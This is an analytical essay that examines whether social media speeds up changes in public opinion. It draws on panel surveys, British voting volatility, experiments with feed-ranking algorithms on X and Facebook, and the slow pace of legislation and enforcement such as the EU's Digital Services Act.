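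One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If these people had settled views and had given just one stray answer, about half, or 129, should have repeated their second answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did. Only the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, are evidence of a lasting change of mind.

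About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change. On most of them, fewer than 1% of people seemed to have changed their views persistently, and the share never exceeded 5%. Confidence in the executive branch changed most, largely because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between two of the interviews, so people were judging a different administration. All six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change during years when the issue was prominent in American politics. Views on public spending were also relatively changeable, but they depend partly on how much the government is spending at the time.

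The method can fail to identify two kinds of individual change that matter for Gros's argument. If everybody moved in the same direction by the same amount, the statistical model would count this only as a shift in the national average. If people changed their minds and changed them back between interviews, their answers would look like random error around a settled view. The results are therefore good evidence that Americans rarely make lasting changes to their views, but poor evidence against rapid swings that soon reverse. They also cover only eight years, so they cannot show whether people used to change their minds even less often.

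Later studies have found more change, but they haven't overturned the general picture. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and found that changes within individuals are common but usually small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six much longer-running panels, finds that people make some lasting changes in adulthood, but that these are small compared with the stable differences between people. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, by Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), uses simulations to examine how well panel studies can trace changes in individuals' beliefs.

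Dias (2025) emphasises in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* that many people's answers do fluctuate from one interview to the next. He also found no compelling evidence that stable opinions are much more principled than unstable ones, so a voter who gives the same answer for ten years has not necessarily thought about it. According to a summary by the Migration Policy Centre, some people's views on immigration are consistently more changeable than others'. A changeable minority could decide a close election even if the national average hardly moved.

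Party loyalty is one of the few measures that allow a comparison with the period before social media. The political scientist Donald Green told PsyPost, in *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise*, that Americans' attachments to their parties since Donald Trump entered politics were about as stable as in panel surveys going back to the 1950s. He had expected to find that they had weakened. The finding applies to the short term, which the study contrasts with what happens over several years. In an experiment with X's feed, users' opinions on issues shifted but their partisanship did not.

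Even large changes of opinion can take years. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* (2026) describes how scepticism about vaccines had little connection with party in the early 2010s, or leaned slightly towards the cultural left. By the early 2020s it was much more common among Republicans than Democrats. This shift took about a decade, although people argued about vaccines online every day.

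### Restless voters

Votes are the best evidence that some opinion now moves fast, at least in Britain. Researchers measure electoral volatility either in aggregate, as the change in parties' national vote shares between elections, or individually, as the proportion of voters who switch party. If a million voters moved from Labour to the Conservatives and another million moved the other way, individual volatility would be high, but these moves would add nothing to aggregate volatility.

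Aggregate volatility in Britain's 2024 general election was more than double its 2019 level and higher than in any other election except 1931, according to *Why are voters switching parties more than ever?* by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns to change the voting system. The 1931 peak came before the internet, and volatility was much lower in 2019, when the internet was already in wide use, so the record does not show a steady acceleration due to technology.

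Individual voters also commonly switch parties. PoliticsHome's *Why is British electorate so volatile* reports figures from the British Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, for the four elections between 2015 and 2024. On average, 39% of people whose economic and social views pulled them towards different parties defected from their previous party, compared with 33% of other voters.

About 10 million people voted in 2024 for a different party from the one they chose in 2019, according to a 2025 analysis in the newsletter Comment is Freed. The switching continued after the election. A quarter of the way through the new parliament, only just over half of voters still supported the party they had backed in 2024, and Labour's poll rating had fallen by 40%.

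Voters can switch parties often without changing their views. Someone who has wanted less immigration for 15 years could have voted for the anti-EU party UKIP in 2015, the Conservatives in 2019 and Reform UK in 2024. Support can also stay concentrated in the same places while the individual supporters change. The Political Quarterly reports that UKIP's results in 2015 were the best predictor of where Reform UK did well in 2024, yet only 37% of Reform's voters in 2024 had voted for UKIP in 2015.

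The Electoral Reform Society attributes part of the volatility to weaker party loyalties. These could make voters more sensitive to what parties do without making their views change any faster. A voter may leave a party over a tax rise that their grandparents would have forgiven, even if their political views are the same.

The first premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about party support. Hashtags did come and go faster on Twitter, but there is little evidence that people's views on policy change faster than they did before social media. Support for a British government, however, can change substantially in little more than a year. That may be fast enough for Gros's argument, since his model becomes unstable when the time scale of opinion falls to between 7 and 15 months. But the model concerns voters' values, and applying it to party support also requires assuming that governments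 change their policies when their poll ratings fall.

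## What recommendation algorithms add

Hashtags came and went faster on Twitter in 2016 than in 2013, but feed ranking can't explain the speedup during most of those years, because Twitter's feed was chronological until 2016. Twitter did already have a list of trending topics. Most large platforms now order feeds with software that predicts what each user will react to. The argument's second premise is that this software adds to the speed or force of opinion.

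### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Twitter and Instagram switched to it in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop for people who build or study such systems. The notes that X (2026) published with its code describe its feed roughly as follows.

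1. Gather candidates. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, then searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's past reactions. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.
2. Predict reactions. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger over it, follow its author and so on. It also estimates the chance of unwelcome reactions, such as blocking or reporting the author.
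3. Weight and add. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, so that score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where p is the probability of a reaction and w is its weight. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.
4. Sort. The system lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear too often, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the posts with the highest scores.
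5. Learn from the response. Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history behind later predictions. The system also looks up how much engagement each post has already had, so an early response can affect who sees it afterwards.

X's notes do not include the sizes of the weights, but an earlier version of the code did. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, in March 2023 a like counted as half a repost, a reply as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75 reposts.

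Suppose a council posts the new timetable for its night buses, and a local commentator posts that only idiots take the night bus. For a particular user, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like for the timetable, a 4% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply. For the insult, it predicts 3%, 1% and 4%. With the weights from 2023, the scores are

timetable: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.225

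insult: 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.04 = 1.105

The user is more than three times as likely to like the timetable and four times as likely to repost it, yet the insult gets nearly five times the score. If a reply counted the same as a repost, the timetable would score higher, by 0.095 to 0.065. The formula gives a grateful reply the same weight as a furious one. Negative weights can also reverse the order. If the user also had a 1% chance of reporting the insult, and a report counted for minus 100 reposts (an invented figure), the insult's score would fall to 0.105, below the timetable's.

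Something similar seems to have happened on X. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere collected the feeds of 715 American users and asked them about their values. The algorithm favoured posts that clashed with those values, and people replied to such posts out of annoyance, according to *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gault (2026) reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the effect was greater for Democrats. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has said that the platform has since cut its recommendations of such posts to about a tenth.

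Real ranking systems are more complicated than the example, and many of the complications exist because engagement is a poor guide to quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often add hundreds of terms, including estimates of whether a post is clickbait or comes from a reliable source. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Platforms have a commercial reason to make some of these changes. When Facebook removed several quality measures for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

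### Speed, force and direction

Ranking could make posts spread faster or further. It could also make people react more strongly to what they read, which in Gros's terms would raise their sensitivity. Or it could change which views people see, pushing opinion in one direction without increasing its speed or sensitivity. Only greater speed or sensitivity would make the feedback loop between voters and governments less stable, but critics of algorithms often don't distinguish between these effects.

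Recommendation algorithms plausibly affect how far posts spread. In a chronological feed, a post reaches the followers of its author and of anyone who reposts it. In X's ranked feed, it can also reach strangers even if nobody reposts it. The ranked feed also favours popular posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Part of that gap may reflect age, since many posts in a chronological feed have had little time to collect likes.

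People also pay more attention to posts near the top. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts in different positions, and asked which they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. For example, if a quarter of people would have chosen it at the top, about 17% would choose it lower down. Participants did not find a post any more trustworthy, relevant or well made when it was at the top, and few thought that position had influenced them.

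### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known feed experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta and a group of outside academics altered the feeds of consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some people on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. These users spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost 50%, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

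Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

Another experiment in the same project bears more directly on cascades because it removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Cascades reach Facebook users mostly through reshared posts, so these people were largely cut off from cascades on the platform. They saw less political news overall, and the share of their news that came from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%. In the sample, they also knew slightly less about the news. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on polarization, trust in the media or belief that the election was legitimate.

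Stronger measures had little more effect. In another experiment, Meta reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which had no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude. The project also paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations in both groups, too little to rule out chance. If leaving Facebook for six weeks barely changes how people feel about the parties, reordering their posts is unlikely to change it much over a similar period.

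A serious objection to the chronological experiment is that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's usual algorithm during the study. These "break-glass" measures, as Meta called them, were meant to limit misinformation about voter fraud, so the control group had an unusually cautious algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another set of data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures may have caused much of that difference.

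Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the dates of the measures and the experiment do not match exactly, so one figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Their criticism most weakens the conclusion that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protected people from misinformation. It weakens the findings about attitudes less, because a large change in what people saw still made no detectable difference to their opinions. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm altered by the measures, and the ordinary algorithm might have had more influence. Facebook's algorithm has also changed since then, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes.

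### Switching X's algorithm on

The 2020 experiments tested what happens when people lose an algorithm they already have, and Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people get one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Working independently of X, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, recorded which feed each already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

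Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved several political opinions to the right. Those who switched prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, 42.5% of the time, compared with 37.8% for those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

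Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. On each of these three questions, people who moved to the chronological feed differed by about one point or less from those who kept the algorithm, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This group was three times as large as the other, so having too few participants does not explain the result. Neither switch significantly changed people's partisanship or affective polarization.

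Whom people followed seems to explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, somewhat more conservative posts, and fewer posts by news organisations, which supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. Among people who had just switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. Somebody who follows an activist on the algorithm's suggestion will keep seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed. When the researchers compared the chronological feeds of both groups, they found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had used the algorithm.

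This weakens the null results from 2020 as evidence against the second premise. Turning off an algorithm after several years may be a poor test of its influence, because the user keeps the list of accounts it helped to build. (Facebook users might have built up their lists in the same way, but the experiment on X cannot confirm it.)

The result from switching the algorithm on also has weaknesses. It rests on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, which only 24% of participants used at the start. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a degree and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences. People who like to control their feeds might also react differently to losing that control. The changes in opinion appeared to be concentrated among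 Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

A shift of about five points in seven weeks would be fast for public opinion. But most users already had the algorithm in 2023, and there is no sign that it was still moving their opinions to the right. An algorithm could shift people's views once, when they first start using it, without making those views change faster afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that X's algorithm influenced which views people saw and held, but weak evidence that it made opinion change faster.

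The effect could recur if a platform's owner kept changing what the algorithm favoured. X often changes its feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X released a new version of its code in January 2026, built on technology from the AI model Grok. In July, X fixed a fault that may have put too many posts from accounts that users didn't follow in the main feed, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). The 2026 feed may therefore not push opinion in the same direction as the 2023 feed did, or as strongly.

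### Feeds with less hostility

A chronological feed removes the useful parts of an algorithm along with the harmful ones. Other researchers have kept the algorithm and moved particular kinds of post up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X without the company's help, in an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each person's feed to a server and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

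The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds were left unchanged for the first three. For the remaining week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's. Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have answered just to please the researchers.

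Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in American attitudes. Those attitudes change slowly, so the comparison makes a small shift sound large. The confidence interval for the group that became warmer runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

The results on emotion are more relevant to how strongly people react. In short surveys inside the feed, people were about five points angrier on a 100-point scale when they saw more hostile posts, and five points less angry when they saw fewer. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotion. A feed that makes people angry for an evening would help a rumour spread that evening but might have little effect on how they vote two years later.

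The experiment also suggests that hostile posts are less profitable than many people assume. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing hostile posts did not significantly change how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people either to a control group or to one of five rankings, three of which they had chosen through a competition. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second did this and also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. A fourth showed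 people posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

Taken together, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. Only the ranking that also demoted insults and the one that added news had statistically significant effects when considered separately.

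The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences of social media, mainly with the extra news and the challenges to stereotypes.

The two experiments tested different changes, so their results are hard to compare directly. But six months of altered feeds had about the same effect on people's feelings as one week did, so the results don't suggest that the effect builds up over time. The changes also applied only in desktop browsers. Since people do most of their scrolling on phones, participants still saw many ordinary feeds, and a fuller treatment might have had a larger effect.

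### Why one person's feed is a poor test

All these field experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they cannot show how fast a cascade would travel if nobody's feed were ranked. Suppose a rumour is spreading on a platform with ten million users, ten thousand of whom have a chronological feed for an experiment. Those ten thousand may see the rumour an hour later or not at all, but everyone else still sees it near the top of a ranked feed and shares it as before. The rumour crosses the country at practically the same speed and reaches the ten thousand users' relatives, newspapers and members of parliament, so they and the control group feel the effects of the same cascade.

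The difference could be large because a small change in how often people share can greatly change the size of a cascade. If ranking raised the average number of further shares that each share leads to from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected total would double from 5 to 10. Giving one user in a thousand a chronological feed would then lower the average only to 0.8999 and the expected total to 9.99.

Researchers could measure how much less the ten thousand participants shared and work out what would happen if everybody cut back as much, but that would leave out any change in what people post. If insults stopped attracting an audience, a politician who posts them might try something else. Participants in an experiment still see posts that people wrote for the old algorithm, and posts passed on by friends with ordinary feeds. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the platforms' own long-running tests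 of chronological feeds measured effects on viewers and did not estimate effects on the people who make posts or on other users.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate such wider effects, but they expect that changing the ranking for all users would reduce polarization more than their experiment did. That seems plausible, since calmer people would presumably share calmer posts, but it isn't certain, because people who post for a living would also learn to exploit the new ranking.

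A laboratory experiment can avoid part of the problem by letting each participant's behaviour change what the next one sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model of a ranked list in which people click more often on items near the top and on items that match their politics. Each click gives an item one point, with extra points if the reader also likes or shares it, and items with more points move up the list. Another setting determines how much readers on the left, centre and right affect each other's lists.

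The researchers first measured how 432 Americans responded to lists of ten news articles about the same event. Each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so the top item would get a little over twice as many clicks as an equally appealing item in tenth place. People at the political extremes said they would like or share nearly half of what they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

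Then 1,534 people used lists that changed as participants clicked. Some lists ranked articles by clicks alone and were the same for everybody, and centrist articles tended to rise towards the top. In others, left, right and centre each had their own ranking, and an article got 101 points when somebody liked or shared it and one point when somebody only clicked on it. With these separate rankings, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist ones.

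This shows how a minority's enthusiasm can change what everyone else reads. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects, although simulations suggested that personalisation did more to drive the two sides apart. It also measured clicks but did not test whether people changed their minds. The participants did not form a network, so the experiment could not measure how quickly a story would spread through one.

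The nearest thing to a test of whole cascades is the set of changes Facebook made around the 2020 election. A study in the Meta project, which Iyer summarises, traced how posts spread among all adult American users. It found that views of large misinformation cascades fell almost to zero in the two weeks before election day, when Facebook was introducing emergency measures. A company can apparently stop many large cascades. But Facebook changed several things at once, and for everybody, so there was no comparison group and the study cannot isolate the effect of ranking. The study also found that misinformation spread more slowly than other content on Facebook, whereas false news had spread faster than true news on Twitter. A platform's design and moderation seem to strongly affect how fast cascades spread.

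### Automated accounts and AI-written posts

Language models can write posts more cheaply than people can, and automated accounts can react to them within seconds. A campaign could publish a hundred versions of a rumour, have its own accounts reply to each, and use the ranking system to identify the version that real people respond to. This is a common warning about AI and elections, and in 2024 the Romanian authorities suspected coordinated TikTok accounts of something similar. Such a campaign can change opinion only if its fake reactions raise a post's rank, the higher rank attracts human readers, and the post persuades or provokes enough of them.

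Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of this chain, though their participants were human. Chan and colleagues found that a higher position attracts readers, but that showing the number of upvotes and comments made no significant difference to which posts people chose. If that holds more widely, a thousand fake likes would win a post more readers by moving it up the feed than by influencing people who saw the total. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, a single like could outweigh a hundred clicks, so a few automated accounts could have controlled the ranking. However, their system had no defences, while X's code includes tools for detecting spam, and real platforms probably give likes less extreme weights.

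The feed experiments were not designed to measure how AI-written posts affect opinion. Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, not by whether a person had written them. Vosoughi and colleagues found that automated accounts gave false news no advantage on Twitter, but this finding may be out of date because their data end in 2017, when such accounts could not hold a convincing conversation.

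Automated posts may also make it harder to tell whether attention is speeding up. Programs that post without reading anything would raise the production of content but not its consumption. In the model by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, this would make a topic's peaks higher as well as faster. A researcher counting hashtags could then record a surge of collective attention that involved hardly any people.

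## Why political institutions respond slowly

The argument's third premise is that institutions respond to opinion only after a long delay. Suppose a country's voters come to want free school lunches, which their government opposes. They have to wait for an election, the new government has to agree on a scheme and get it through parliament, and then schools have to build kitchens and hire cooks. Political delay therefore has three parts: waiting for an election, deciding, and carrying out the decision. But a government that reads the polls may give way before an election, and a minister who already has the legal powers doesn't need a new law.

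### Waiting for an election

If a country votes every four years, someone who changes her mind the day after polling day waits almost four years for another chance to vote, while someone who changes his mind the day before waits one day. If a change of mind is equally likely at any moment in the term, the average wait is

(1/4) ∫₀⁴ (4 − t) dt = 2 years.

A quarter of these voters wait more than three years. With any fixed term, the average wait is half its length, or one year for the American House of Representatives and two and a half years for the European Parliament.

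Irregular timing can lengthen the average wait for the next election. Suppose parliaments alternately last two years and six, so that the average term is still four years. Three-quarters of the time, voters are in a six-year parliament, with an average wait of three years. The rest of the time they are in a two-year parliament, with an average wait of one year. The overall average is 2.5 years, compared with two years if every parliament lasted four. However, early elections often follow a collapse in the government's support, so they may come just when many voters have changed their minds.

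Two years is only a benchmark, because people don't change their minds at random moments. People persuaded in the last week of a campaign hardly wait at all. But a voter who wants free school lunches may be in the minority at the next election, or may dislike everything else about the party that offers them, and so wait several terms.

### Five years to the first fine

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, shows how long the other two parts can take. It requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content and to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks such as election manipulation. eucrim's *New EU rules for online platforms* gives the date of the proposal, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* covers the negotiations, and a European Commission list covers enforcement against X.

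| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 25 November 2021 | National governments agree their position | 11 |
| 23 April 2022 | Governments and Parliament reach a provisional deal | 16 |
| 5 July 2022 | Parliament votes for the law | 19 |
| 19 October 2022 | Both sides sign it | 22 |
| 16 November 2022 | The law enters into force | 23 |
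| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates X as a very large platform | 28 |
| End of August 2023 | The first designated platforms have to comply | 32 |
| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings against X | 36 |
| 17 February 2024 | The law applies to all platforms | 38 |
| 12 July 2024 | The Commission sends X its preliminary findings | 43 |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million | 60 |

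The first fine under the Act came ten days short of five years after the proposal. Deciding on the Act took 22 months, and carrying it out took about 37 more. The full delay was longer, because EU leaders were already calling for a proposal in early October 2020, and some of the public may have wanted such a law long before that.

Some of the time went on giving X a fair hearing, because the Commission must let a company respond to its preliminary findings before fining it, as Lacourt (2024) explains in *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, a commentary written before the first fine, attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and partly to the politics of the EU's trade negotiations with the United States at the time.

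On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Commission formally asked X about terrorist content, hate speech and disinformation on the platform. It fined X two years later, but for other violations. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had sold misleading blue ticks, kept a defective archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. In January 2026, the Commission announced an investigation into X's recommender systems.

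X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026, the American government applied to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

Later cases show no clear trend towards faster enforcement. The Commission took just under 24 months from opening proceedings to fining X, about 19 months with the shopping site Temu, and 28 with its rival AliExpress. It got a much quicker result in April 2024, when TikTok suspended rewards for watching videos on its TikTok Lite app two days after the Commission opened proceedings and threatened emergency measures.

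### Four weeks to a gun ban

Parliaments can also act quickly. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The government introduced a bill to ban most semi-automatic firearms on 1 April, parliament passed it by 119 votes to 1 on 10 April, and it took effect two days later. A 1997 government review had recommended tighter limits on military-style weapons, but successive parliaments had done little in response.

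The rest of the response was much slower. A second law, which set up a firearms register, took from September 2019 to June 2020 to pass. The register did not open until June 2023, about four years after the attack, whereas the first law had taken four weeks.

New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so a law needs fewer approvals there than in the EU, where the European Parliament and enough national governments must agree. But the EU can also act quickly. In March 2020, it adopted a regulation to release money for healthcare 17 days after the Commission proposed it, through the same basic procedure that took 22 months for the Digital Services Act. Kirpsza, in *Time is of the essence*, examined 599 controversial EU laws from 1999 to 2009 and found that the EU decided urgent proposals faster.

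These cases limit the third premise but don't refute it. Governments don't routinely change the law within weeks, but they can when an emergency puts one issue ahead of all others and few politicians object. Public demands are also likely to change fastest in emergencies. If so, the delay is often shortest on the issues where fast-changing opinion would make a long delay most dangerous. An average delay across all laws would not show this.

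### Long stillness and sudden change

The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have a general explanation for why governments leave an issue alone for decades and then act all at once. Supporters of a policy change have to get it onto a crowded agenda, assemble a majority and overcome anyone with a veto. Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles institutional friction. Weak demand for change doesn't justify the effort, so policy stays the same until the pressure is great enough to overcome them, and then it changes a lot.

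Suppose the public wants spending on flood defences to rise by £1 million a year, but parliament takes up the subject only when spending is £10 million too low. Spending stays flat for ten years and then jumps by £10 million, so the delay ranges from nine years for the first million to none for the last. No single delay describes this system well, and a feedback loop can behave differently when its delays vary than when they are all the same.

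Budgets are a convenient place to look for this pattern, because governments set them every year and express them in numbers. If spending responded smoothly to many small, independent pressures, its yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Friction should produce more tiny changes than a bell curve, more huge ones, and fewer in between. Statisticians often measure this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴,

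where x is a yearly change, μ is the average change and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Researchers often subtract that 3, so that a positive figure means more extreme changes than a bell curve would produce.

For example, suppose one department's budget moves by 2% every year, up or down at random. A second department's budget stays the same in 24 years out of 25 and moves by 10% in the remaining year, also up or down at random. Both have a standard deviation of 2%, but the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second has a kurtosis of 25. The formula raises changes to the fourth power, so rare large jumps greatly increase the kurtosis.

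Jones (2003) compared 15 sets of American data, covering government budgets, other stages of policymaking, election results and stock market returns. All 15 had positive excess kurtosis. Baumgartner (2009) compared institutions within several countries and found that kurtosis was higher where decisions were harder to make. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found small changes with occasional large jumps in the budgets of many Western democracies, at different levels of government and under both presidents and prime ministers. Differences between countries matched differences in their formal institutions.

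The stock market result suggests that friction does not cause every jump. Share prices jump even though traders can buy and sell in seconds, presumably because important news arrives in bursts. Stronger evidence for friction is that institutions with higher decision costs have jumpier outputs. But kurtosis measures the size of changes, not how long people waited for them. A government that doubled its defence budget the week after an invasion would add to the kurtosis even though it had responded quickly.

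The mathematical form of the supposed law is also less certain than the general pattern. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues fitted the budget changes with a power law, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, but other distributions can look nearly straight too. In 2020, Jones, Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig warned about testing for power laws this way, and *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises their warning.

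Policy can still be slow to change after a new government takes office. *Nonlinear Fiscal Transitions and the Dynamics of Public Expenditure Reform* (2026) models a budget in which existing laws, wage agreements and contracts limit how much each kind of spending can change in a year. Cutting a benefit may require a new law, whereas pension spending can rise automatically as people age and payments rise with prices. The length of the delay can therefore depend on whether voters want more or less spending.

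### Slowness as a safeguard

Some of this delay is deliberate. The *Federalist* papers were essays published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the American constitution. No. 63, which historians generally attribute to James Madison, defends the Senate as a check on a public that may briefly demand measures it will later regret. Madison thought such a body could have spared the Athenians from "the tyranny of their own passions", which led them to condemn citizens to death and then put up statues to them. He still thought the public's considered judgement should prevail in the end.

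Madison accepted that people spread across a large country were less likely to catch violent passions from each other than people in a crowded city. But he warned that they might also believe false stories for longer, and he did not think size alone made a senate unnecessary. Social media has since removed much of the protection that distance provided.

Modern constitutions contain many such pauses. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected chamber can pass them without its consent. In Sweden, parliament usually has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Courts in many countries can strike down laws that violate the constitution, and American federal agencies generally have to publish draft regulations and consider public comments before adopting them.

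These pauses protect against a passing mood only if somebody can still change the decision. Suppose a notorious murder leads the public to demand longer prison sentences, but six months later most people no longer want them. If a second chamber drops the bill at that point, the delay has prevented a mistake. If the government passes the bill anyway, the public gets a law that most people no longer want, and the delay contributes to the instability that Gros describes.

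Time spent on an agreement can also save time later. The Loop's *Are parties wasting time negotiating coalition deals* reports that coalition governments that bargained longer before taking office made more reforms, although the benefit levelled off at around 100 days. Longer talks may have helped the parties learn what their partners would accept.

The same safeguards can delay long-standing, reasonable demands. Southern senators used the Senate's rules to block civil rights bills for decades.

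### Power shifts to the executive

Scheuerman replies to Madison that a slow legislature may no longer keep government slow. In the traditional division of labour, as Van Kersbergen summarises it, legislatures make rules for the future, courts judge past actions, and the executive deals with the present. A legislature can only make good rules for a future it can roughly predict. When society changes faster, predictions get worse and laws go out of date sooner, so more decisions fall to the executive, which can act at once. A senate might spend a year on a bill while the president settles the matter by decree in an afternoon. Madison's safeguard would then apply to a shrinking share of decisions.

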